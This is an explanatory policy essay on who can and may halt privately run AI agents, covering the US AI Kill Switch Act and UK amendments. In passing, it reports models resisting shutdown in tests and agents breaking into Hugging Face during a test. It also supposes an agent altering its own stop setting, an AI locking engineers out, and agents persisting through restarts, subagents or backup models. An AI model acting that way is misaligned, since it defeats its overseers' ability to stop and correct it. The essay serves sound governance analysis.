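# Who may halt or constrain privately operated AI agents

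## What it takes to halt an AI agent, and who is able to do it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Companies and individuals run these agents with little supervision, and an agent can harm people who never agreed to deal with it. In 2024 Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, warned in *The Atlantic* that no framework existed for "how and under what authority to turn them off", and compared abandoned agents to space junk. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, repeats the warning.

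Several parties might claim the authority to halt an AI agent. A public authority is a court, regulator or minister acting under powers given by law. The developer trained the model, the host owns the servers, network or platform that the agent runs on or passes through, and the operator runs the agent for its own purposes. An affected party is someone who does not run the agent but whose systems, property or safety it harms or threatens. Which of them may rightly stop an agent is a moral and legal question, but the answer depends a good deal on who is able to stop it, because a court order to halt an agent has no effect until someone who controls part of the agent acts.

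### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts that matter for stopping it: the model, the program that executes the model's outputs, the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that open outside accounts, and the computing hardware. Kolt describes the program as scaffolding around a language model. It handles planning, memory and tool use. The tools let an agent query a search engine or make a payment with its user's credentials.

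To have an AI assistant trade shares and answer email, an owner might run a small program on a rented cloud server. Every few minutes, the program collects share prices and new mail and sends them, with the owner's standing instructions, to a model that a developer hosts on its own machines. The model returns text, such as "sell 200 shares" or "tell the accountant that the papers will arrive on Friday." The model has no direct connection to the brokerage or the mailbox, so the program performs the action, using one key from the broker and another from the email provider. It then reports the result to the model, and the loop repeats.

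The agent therefore depends on two sets of hardware, the developer's and the cloud firm's, and two more companies control the accounts. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has organised the stopping of dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that the phrase "kill switch" is misleading because it suggests a single control, when several parties each hold only part of it. If one of them cuts off its part, the agent may carry on through the others.

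### Five places to stop it

**Model access.** The developer can refuse the program's requests by closing the owner's account or withdrawing the model. The assistant then receives no new decisions from that model, but its program is still running with a working broker key, and an order it placed yesterday, to sell if the price drops below a limit, is still waiting in the broker's system. If the owner wrote the program to switch to a second supplier when the first fails, the assistant may be back within seconds. Withdrawing a model also affects everyone who uses it. In June 2026, according to Perez, the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and the company cut off every user from both because it could not sort users by nationality.

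The most direct way to halt an agent is for its owner to end the program. The owner is also the person most likely to know what the agent was doing at the time. But ending the program may not fully halt the agent. Servers often run a supervising tool that restarts any program that stops, and the credentials stay valid for any other copy that holds them. The program may also have started other agents. Kolt gives the example of AutoGPT, an early agent that could create subagents to help with a task, and cites a warning by Alan Chan and colleagues that stopping an agent may require action against its subagents too.

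*Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, discusses programs whose owners have walked away, leaving no operator to ask to halt them. A monthly subscription creates a checkpoint, because somebody has to keep paying and the payments lead back to a person. An owner who buys ten years of computing in advance removes that checkpoint, and Zittrain expects that it could then be very hard to find where the agent is running, especially if the owner wanted it to persist.

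A cloud host can suspend the server it rents to an agent's owner, which stops the agent's program and anything else the owner keeps there. A firm that rents out bare servers ordinarily sees a customer account, processor use and traffic, and may not know that the customer is running an agent, let alone what the agent is for. After the suspension, any order the agent has open with a broker stays open, and subagents on other firms' servers keep running. The owner can also start a backup copy elsewhere, and the model will respond to it as before.

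**Credentials.** The companies that issued the keys can cancel them, and usually the owner can too. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes developing standards for this purpose, including an authorisation framework in the Model Context Protocol, which agents use to reach outside tools and data. The framework builds on OAuth, which lets an account holder grant a program limited permission without handing over a password. That permission can later be withdrawn without affecting others. If the broker cancels the trading key, the assistant keeps answering email and the model keeps proposing trades, but the trades all fail. Credentials are therefore the most precise of the five places to halt an agent, but some access keys keep working until they expire, and cancelling a key does not necessarily cancel the orders that the program placed with it.

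**The network.** An internet provider can cut the server's connection, and any website or mail system that the assistant contacts can refuse its traffic. Most affected parties can only refuse the traffic. A stranger whom the assistant pesters can block its messages, but it will keep writing to everyone else and may get past the block with a new address. The stranger also doesn't learn who is responsible. Zittrain proposes a kind of licence plate for agents, a label on their traffic that gives a way to reach the responsible person or process without revealing a name to everyone who sees it. Both the police and ordinary businesses, such as a pizza shop, would be suspicious of an agent without one.

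To shut the assistant down permanently, the owner has to stop the program, disable the restart tool, revoke two credentials and cancel the open orders. No one else can do all of this. The broker comes closest to preventing financial harm because it can cancel both the key and the orders, but it has no control over the email. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, as Perez notes, so stopping an agent reliably requires controls outside the agent.

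### Halting and constraining

Halting an agent means ending its operation, either everywhere or at one of the places where it runs. Constraining it means leaving it running with less access, speed, computing power or permission. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* covers these in separate sections, one on restricting an agent's possible actions and requiring approval, the other on interruptibility. Perez makes a related distinction between hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, and soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. The broker in the example could constrain the assistant by letting it read the account but not trade, or by holding every order above a certain size until the owner approves it.

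A constraint can also be in place before anything goes wrong. Zittrain borrows one from internet routing, where each packet of data carries a limit on the number of hops it may make between machines. Routers discard packets that have used up their hops, so misdirected traffic does not circulate forever. An agent could similarly pause after a set number of steps until a person restarts it. A label stating the limit, such as a million steps, would give others some information about the agent. Routers enforce the hop limit whatever the sender wants, but an owner who controls an agent's program can remove its step limit, so the host or the model's developer would also need to count steps.

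The choice between halting and constraining an agent matters because a halt can itself cause damage. Suppose the assistant has bought shares and is about to sell a matching position that would protect its owner from a fall in price. If the host suspends the server between the two trades, the owner is left with a risk that the owner did not choose and the assistant was not instructed to take. Kolt notes that termination may be costly or impractical where people rely on agents in high-stakes settings. Perez draws a comparison with process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the hazardous release that operators fear, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in sequence.

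Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats rollbacks, which are tools that void or undo an agent's actions, as a separate piece of infrastructure. A broker may be able to reverse a mistaken trade, but nobody can undo an email that the recipient has already read.

### Three kinds of private operation

How many of the five places an outsider can reach depends on how the agent is run.

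Some agents run inside the company that developed them. That company trained the model, runs the program, issues the internal credentials and owns or rents the hardware, so it can stop nearly everything by itself and inspect what the agent is doing without anyone's permission. Outsiders have very little information and may in practice be able to act only on their own networks. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing that it came from agents in an OpenAI test.

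Other agents are hosted for customers, and how control is divided depends on the product. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser to order groceries and book flights for its users. When the vendor supplies both the model and the running program, as in this kind of service, it can both end the process and refuse access to the model, while the customer mainly controls the instructions and accounts. Control of the trading assistant is more scattered, because its owner wrote the program and rented a server from a different firm. In both cases, at least one company other than the operator can interrupt the agent, and its contract with the operator may specify when.

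A self-hosted agent runs on machines that its operator controls, and no developer or cloud firm can switch it off. This requires a model with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the model files for anyone with enough hardware to copy and run. Running only the agent's program on one's own machine is not enough. AutoGPT's code was public, but the agent originally relied on OpenAI's GPT-4, so OpenAI could have refused its requests wherever the program ran.

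If the owner of the trading assistant moves it to a computer in the spare room and replaces the hosted model with an open one, model access and the cloud server are no longer among the five places where others could halt it. The broker can still cancel its key, the email provider can still close the mailbox and the internet provider can still cut the line, but no company can end the agent's operation as a whole. If an agent run this way needs no outside account to do harm, for instance because it attacks poorly secured machines, others can halt it only through the network or with physical access to the hardware.

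### Capacity, legal authority and legitimacy

Capacity to stop is the practical ability to halt or constrain an agent, whether or not one is entitled to use it. Ability and entitlement need to be kept separate because discussions of off-switches easily confuse them. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists shutdown among the technical mechanisms that computer scientists are exploring, along with human approval, automatic monitoring and identifiers for agents. It then lists the legal questions that such mechanisms raise: whether an agent's acts bind its user in contract, how to allocate liability for harm, and whether anyone is criminally liable. It does not list the question of who may use the shutdown.

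Perez treats that omission as the central problem and begins with the escalator, where it hardly arises. Everyone present is both able and permitted to press the red button beside it. With agents, ability and permission often belong to different people. For example, a thief who has stolen the trading assistant's broker key can interfere with it but has no right to, while a judge may have every right to order it stopped but no means of stopping it directly.

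Legal authority is a power recognised by law to order or carry out a halt. It can come from a statute, a court's jurisdiction or a contract. The owner of the assistant has it as a matter of course. The law of human agents suggests why that may not be enough. Under the common law, Kolt explains, a principal ends an agency relationship by revoking the agent's authority, and the relationship can also end once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer consents. Both rules assume an agent who can understand the news and go home. A program whose owner has changed his mind will place the next trade anyway, until somebody ends the process or cancels the key. (Kolt uses agency law as an analogy only; the apparent consensus among lawyers is that software cannot legally be an agent.)

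Legitimacy is the moral justification for holding and using a power, and a legal power may lack it. A regulator with a valid statutory power to halt agents might use it against a newspaper's research assistant because the newspaper criticised the government. Conversely, a technician at the cloud firm who suspends the trading assistant while it empties a pensioner's account may breach the firm's contract and still do the right thing.

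Philosophers disagree about what makes authority legitimate. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The owner of the assistant already has reason not to injure strangers. If a broker can see the same fault spreading through hundreds of customers' agents, the owner will probably do better by obeying its order to stop. A host that can see only processor use has a weaker claim to authority, even if it has full control of the server.

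Allen Buchanan, in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), asks instead when anyone is morally justified in wielding political power, which he defines as attempting to be supreme in making, applying and enforcing law within a territory. He argues that whoever wields it must credibly protect at least the most basic human rights, by means that respect those rights, and must have democratic authorisation where the institutions for it can exist. Good judgement about a particular agent would not meet that standard. A cloud firm that suspends a customer under its terms of service has no democratic authorisation, and whether it needs any depends on whether cutting off an agent is an ordinary business decision or an act of government.

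## The view that only public authorities should order a halt

When a cloud firm cuts off a customer's agent because its staff think the agent is dangerous, it is arguably judging the customer's conduct and enforcing that judgement, which is the work of courts and regulators. People who hold this view want a public authority to decide when an agent must stop, and the companies that control parts of the agent to carry out the decision. They are concerned with orders to stop an agent that its operator wants to keep running, so they need not object when an owner switches off her own agent or a website blocks unwanted traffic.

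### Judges in their own cause

The classic argument comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke imagines people living without a government, where anyone may punish a person who breaks the law of nature. In section 13 he admits that this would work badly, because people who judge their own cases favour themselves and their friends, and anger leads them to punish others too harshly. In sections 124 to 126 he says they lack a settled law that everyone accepts as the standard for settling disputes, a "known and indifferent judge" to apply it, and often the power to enforce a just decision.

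The parties that can stop an AI agent all have their own interests. A developer loses revenue if it suspends a large customer, and may gain if it suspends one whose agent competes with its own product. A host that fears a lawsuit has reason to suspend an agent early, since the customer bears most of the loss. An affected party sees the damage to its own systems but little of what the agent does for anyone else.

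Suppose an agent compares air fares for travellers and sends heavy traffic to an airline's website. The airline believes the traffic is overloading its servers, while the agent's operator believes the airline wants to make its fares harder to compare. If the airline is a much larger customer of the agent's cloud host and persuades the host to suspend the agent, the host has decided a dispute between two customers without a published standard and with a financial reason to favour the airline.

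A public authority could do better on each of Locke's points. A legislature can publish the grounds for a halt in advance, so that operators know what to avoid. An official with no stake in the airline or the agent can hear from both and give reasons, which a court can check. The state can also give binding orders to every company that controls part of an agent. If a trading assistant's broker, email provider and cloud host each act on their own judgement, they may leave a trade half finished, whereas a single order could have them act in sequence.

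Locke's argument depends on bias, so a critic could reply that a neutral private arbitrator would do as well as a regulator. Immanuel Kant's version, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), is harder to rebut because it applies even to well-disposed people. They too disagree about what is right, he argues, and without public law each does what seems right to him and owes no deference to anyone else's opinion. Even a perfectly fair host could therefore claim no obedience from its customer beyond what their contract provides. An arbitrator has authority only over people who agreed to arbitration, which excludes strangers harmed by an agent.

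### Exclusive authority or the final say

These arguments justify less than a public monopoly on ordering halts. According to sections 128 to 130 of the *Second Treatise*, people without a government have the power to punish and the power to do what they think necessary for their own preservation. When they join a political society, they give up the power to punish entirely, but they give up the power to preserve themselves only in part, for the law to regulate. Halting an agent in the middle of an attack is closer to protection than to punishment.

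Locke also explains when a person may act without waiting for a judge. In section 207, he says a traveller may kill a robber who threatens him with a sword, even if the traveller's purse holds less than twelve pence, because the robber leaves no time to appeal to the law. But the traveller may not hurt a man who refuses to return £100 left in his keeping. By the same reasoning, a company could cut off an agent that is deleting its files, but would have to go to court about an agent that has spent a month copying its prices.

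Locke's argument does rule out giving the company the final decision. If a host suspends an agent at two in the morning, an independent body can decide the next day whether the suspension should stand and who should pay for it. A defender of exclusive public authority could answer that the next day is often too late, because the operator may have lost the only hours in which the agent was useful. This is a real drawback of private halts, but official orders share it whenever they stay in force during an appeal.

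Officials can also be judges in their own cause. Locke makes this point in section 13 against people who would give the job of judging to an absolute monarch, since monarchs "are but men". The US government is a large customer of AI companies. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* mentions Pentagon agreements with Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and several others, which are meant to make the military an "AI-first" force. An official who must decide whether to halt a model that the armed forces use has a stake in the decision.

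The view is therefore easiest to defend in a limited form. A public authority should have the final say over a disputed halt, and only a public authority should be able to force an unwilling company to stop an agent. Someone other than the official who gives the order should also have the final review of it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a public power of this kind. They introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. But the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Its thresholds,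 reporting deadline and fines match those that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives for the introduced bill.

An AI system falls under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The test uses market prices, so a developer with its own cheap chips gains no advantage. A company would have to comply only if it operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it, and offers it to third parties through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that resells another developer's model could meet these conditions without having trained a model itself.

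Under the revenue test, if each new model counts as a separate technology, a model released in March would have no revenue from the previous year. Its developer would then have no duties concerning it until at least the following January, the period when outsiders know least about the model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The official who issues the orders would therefore also help decide who is subject to them. In updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, capabilities that bear on national security, and how developers make their model weights available.

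Companies that operate or supply a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from responding to requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report an incident to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework, in which a company could slow the system, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures would disrupt critical infrastructure. These gentler measures might not become compulsory, since the Secretary would only have to consider them.

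**What would count as an incident.** There are four triggers, and all of them exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
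- Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

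The figures for deaths and damage apply only to the third trigger. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text an agent that hides one action from a monitoring program has caused an incident even if it causes no financial loss. This breadth would let the government act on an early warning, but it would also give officials wide discretion, because the only remaining limit on an order's severity is that it must be proportionate to the incident.

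The bill is less clear about misuse. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a power station and it obeys, its operator intended the result but its developer did not. The bill refers to conduct unintended by "a developer or operator", so it is uncertain whether the developer's lack of intent would be enough.

The Secretary of Homeland Security gives the emergency order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal government's civilian cyber defence agency. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither can veto the order. The Secretary of Homeland Security must also determine that an incident "has occurred". A credible risk may be enough for the graduated measures in a company's own framework, but it is not enough for an emergency order.

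The company carries out the order, and the department would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Keeping the weights lets investigators study the model and lets the company restore it if the order was a mistake. The department verifies compliance by audit, inspection or examination of the records, and the Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

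A company that disagrees has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. This first appeal goes to the official who gave the order, the arrangement Locke objected to. The company may also petition an independent judge, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. Operators and users have no right of appeal under the bill, even if the order stops their agents and they have done nothing wrong.

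The maximum fine is $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Fines require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company has not broken the law if it corrects a trivial or technical violation within 30 days of discovering it.

### Two agents under the bill

In a hypothetical case, a developer spent $300 million on computing for a model and earned $2 billion last year by selling access to it. A freight company uses the model to run agents that assign lorries to routes. The company's engineers tell one agent to shut down, but it changes the setting that lets them stop it and keeps reassigning lorries.

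Nobody is hurt and the losses are small, but the agent has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously using AI, so the agent probably counts. That afternoon, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the freight company's account, but closing the model to every customer would be hard to defend as proportionate. The developer would have until Wednesday afternoon to petition for reconsideration. If it ignored the order for three days, it could face fines of up to $60 million. The freight company would receive a notice but could not petition. If its program switches automatically to another supplier's model, the agent may go on assigning lorries.

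The trading assistant's owner has moved it to a home computer, where it runs on a model with open weights. The bill would give the Secretary no power to order the owner to stop it, even if it caused $200 million in damage, because the owner does not offer it to anyone else and earns far less than $500 million from it, and because personal use is exempt. The developer that published the weights might be a covered company if it also sells hosted access to the model, but an order to that developer would cut off its paying customers and leave the assistant running.

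The bill may not cover even the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill applies to technology that a company offers to third parties. But PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, but an environment is hard to call controlled once agents have left it to enter another company's systems. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

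Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute think tank, told Reason that the system had apparently done what it was directed to do and found security weaknesses along the way. If he is right, the agents may not have pursued an unintended goal. Congress could settle the question by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

By 5 October, ten more representatives had joined Moran as cosponsors of the bill, nine of them Democrats, according to PolicyRisk. On 26 November, it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

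### The British amendment

The British counterpart would have worked through data centres. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. Alex Sobel is a Labour and Co-operative MP, and eleven other MPs signed his amendment, including two Conservatives and one Plaid Cymru member. He wrote it with ControlAI, the campaign group that produced *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

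The clause would have allowed regulations that let the Secretary of State (presumably the Technology Secretary) order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre makes available. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before a catastrophe occurred, but only after a compromise. An agent's hiding an action from its monitor would not be enough to meet this test, though it could meet the American one.

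Sobel's clause would also require data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking these rules or about to, regulations could allow officials to close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The officials would then have to give written reasons and tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. The clause contains no equivalent right for an operator that obeys the original direction, but the minister would have to report every direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

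Shutting down a data centre to stop a dangerous agent could also cut off thousands of unrelated customers, so the option of shutting down only the AI system would matter. The clause covers only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so it would probably miss an agent that a company keeps for its own use.

MPs debated Sobel's clause with many others on 16 June 2026 but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that the House voted on and rejected that day, and Sobel's is not among them. The bill then went to the House of Lords without his clause.

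UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 26 August, contains a clause from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, that would let the government's AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems and inspect them. The institute could require a provider to suspend or restrict a system that failed to meet the standards and posed a material risk to essential networks. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Clement-Jones also proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so supporters of a clause that the government opposes have to bring it back at a later stage.

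The government proposed a different power in the same list. Baroness Lloyd of Effra's amendments would let the Secretary of State direct certain organisations, such as those that provide essential services, to stop using a supplier's product if its use creates a national security risk. A water company might have to remove an AI agent from its control room while the agent's developer continued to sell it to other customers. The direction must be necessary and proportionate, and the minister must normally consult both the organisation and the supplier. But the minister may withhold the reasons on national security grounds, and may forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists. Secrecy may sometimes be unavoidable, but it removes much of the supposed advantage of a public authority over a company, because outsiders cannot check the reasons for a direction if they are withheld.

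### Knowing too little and acting too late

Thierer doubts that a shutdown power would help in the emergencies it is meant for. He told Reason that it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the official standard as a target, meeting it and then ceasing to compete on safety. (Security risks and political abuse are further objections to a government power.)

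The Hugging Face case supports him on timing. According to PYMNTS, Hugging Face reported the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. During that week, an agency would not have known which company to order to stop the agents. The bill's reporting duty might not have helped, because it gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. An agent can delete a database in minutes, but the Secretary would have to establish the facts and consult two other officials before acting.

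The sponsors mainly reply that the government will intervene anyway, and will do it badly without a proper power. Lieu argues that federal officials need "clear authority and process". In June, the hacking capabilities of two Anthropic models prompted the Commerce Department to issue an order that led the company to cut off every user of both. MyJoyOnline reports that the department had to use an export law, which Lieu called awkward. A law that provided for suspending particular accounts or disabling one capability would at least have given officials a narrower option.

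Supporters also want companies to prepare for emergencies in advance. MyJoyOnline reports that no law currently requires AI companies to keep a means of shutting down their models, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's complaint that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. The bill would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism before an emergency, and they could use it without waiting for an order. Clement-Jones calls his proposed emergency powers a "vital safety net".

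The lack of knowledge is easier to remedy than the delay. The bill would let the department demand documents and testimony, and Clement-Jones's clause would let experts inspect a system in advance. An agency that had already examined a model might know that disabling its access to a command line would be enough, and could leave the rest of the service running. But it could not learn from an advance inspection which customer's agent was attacking a hospital, and the hospital or the host that carries the traffic will usually notice the attack first.

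Thierer's objection is therefore strong against giving public authorities the exclusive right to halt an agent. Neither the American bill nor Sobel's amendment would do that, because neither forbids a developer or host from acting first, and the bill expects a company to be able to suspend accounts it considers risky. The objection is weaker against letting officials overrule a company that knows about an incident and keeps selling access, because such a dispute can last for days or weeks, long enough for officials to gather evidence.

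Whether the company would obey depends partly on its size. For a developer that earns $500 million a year from its model, 25 days of fines at the maximum rate would equal a year's revenue. A developer that earns $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, and might decide to pay the maximum fine of $20 million a day while it fought the order in court. In that situation, the bill also lets the Secretary refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court to order the company to comply.

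## The view that the companies that build and run agents should decide

People who would leave the decision with developers and operators expect officials to order many shutdowns by mistake, because officials know less about an AI system than the company that built it. A company that defies an order may be protecting its revenue, but it may also know that the order is a mistake. These people also fear that officials will use the power for other purposes. Few of them think companies should answer to nobody. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of the AI Kill Switch Act, accepts that companies may sometimes have to shut down their own systems. He told Reason that the Hugging Face break-in raised legitimate security concerns, but that these did not mean the government should mandate a switch in advance.

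### What companies know

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US and British governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. If somebody reports a weakness, the developer can check whether its other models share it. An official who watches one demonstration of a model finding a software flaw may not know whether older models could have found it too. Operators know how their agents are being used. The freight company in the earlier example knows which lorries are carrying medicine, and therefore which of its agents it can safely stop.

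Some politicians share this caution. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass his own kill-switch bill, aimed at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, objected. According to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), Paul said Congress needed more facts before writing rules that touch the whole economy, and asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown switch. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that month, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

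But a company's knowledge has limits. Amazon's researchers, rather than Anthropic's, found the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the government's order. An operator often knows little about the model it rents. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that such a company can revoke its agent's credentials and take the agent offline in its own systems, but the model's behaviour remains the provider's responsibility. A company can also understand a danger and keep selling the product anyway. Its knowledge is a good reason for officials to consult it before they act, but a weak reason to let it make the final decision.

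### The switch as a weakness

A mechanism that can turn off a widely used model would be valuable to an attacker. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the proposed switch a backdoor, a deliberate vulnerability that defenders then have to guard. If banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, anyone who gains control of the switch could disrupt all of them.

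The article's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data. Each chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field with its messages so that the government could recover the key and listen. According to CyberScoop, researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorised parties exploit this backdoor. But the best-known flaw from that year, found by Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, let users evade the backdoor. His *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) showed that the only check on the field was a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try random values until the chip accepted a false one, and then hold encrypted conversations that the government could not read. The paper did not show that outsiders could use the backdoor, so the Clipper Chip is better evidence that determined people will get around a mandatory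 control than that attackers will take it over.

CyberScoop also concedes that the Clipper Chip threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas a shutdown mechanism threatens the availability of a service. Developers can already make a hosted model unavailable, as Anthropic did within hours in June, and an attacker who gained control of their systems could presumably do the same. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the company in control of the switch, so it would add less risk than a government-held key. It would still add some risk, because a company that expects emergency orders can receive a forged one and would have very little time to check it.

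The article also suggests that foreign governments would not want to run American agents if the law required developers to keep a remote switch ready. This commercial worry has some substance, but the June order cut off foreign users without any such law.

CyberScoop would prefer mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. This is probably the most coherent form of the companies' case. The law would regulate what a company does before release and make it pay for harm afterwards, but the company would decide when to halt. However, liability works slowly and only against a company that can pay. Payment can compensate a hospital for a day's lost records, but it cannot undo a patient's death.

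Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an essay by lawyers and technologists, begins with an imaginary attack. A rogue AI has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air, and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The essay dismisses such scenarios as a basis for policy and asks for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience, on the ground that a kill switch would bring new dangers to critical infrastructure. (The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research centre, lists the essay among its affiliates' work.)

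In the essay's scenario, an order to the locked-out engineers would achieve nothing. But security by design could include a way, out of the AI's reach, to cut the servers' power or network connection, and that would be a kill switch. According to The News International, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told CNN that a kill switch will not work in the long run. If he is right, a company's own switch will eventually fail too.

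### A minimum that becomes the norm

Thierer worries that companies will do no more than the official standard requires, and he bases this partly on the history of drones. He argues that the United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Drones deliver blood to remote villages in parts of Africa, and he says American law forbids such deliveries. American rules would not bind Chinese AI developers, so he expects a shutdown law to put US companies at a disadvantage.

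The drone rules delayed the release of products, which a duty to be able to shut down a model need not do. The two cases become more alike if officials threaten shutdowns to make companies ask permission before releasing a model. Thierer's prediction also depends on companies now competing on safety. Some do advertise their safeguards, but a developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that does not.

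Thierer objects to the power itself, however companies behave. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because government control might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Thierer sees similar First Amendment problems with a switch for AI, since AI systems carry information and communication, and he calls the power "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it.

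### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The main evidence on misuse comes from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. The two sides had been in dispute for months. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

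Relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about releasing Mythos, a model that can find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. At first, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of American companies so that they could fix their software. It later sent the government a list of another 111 trusted organisations. Officials approved the list, but then learned that the company had added about 50 others, including a telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut the firm off soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

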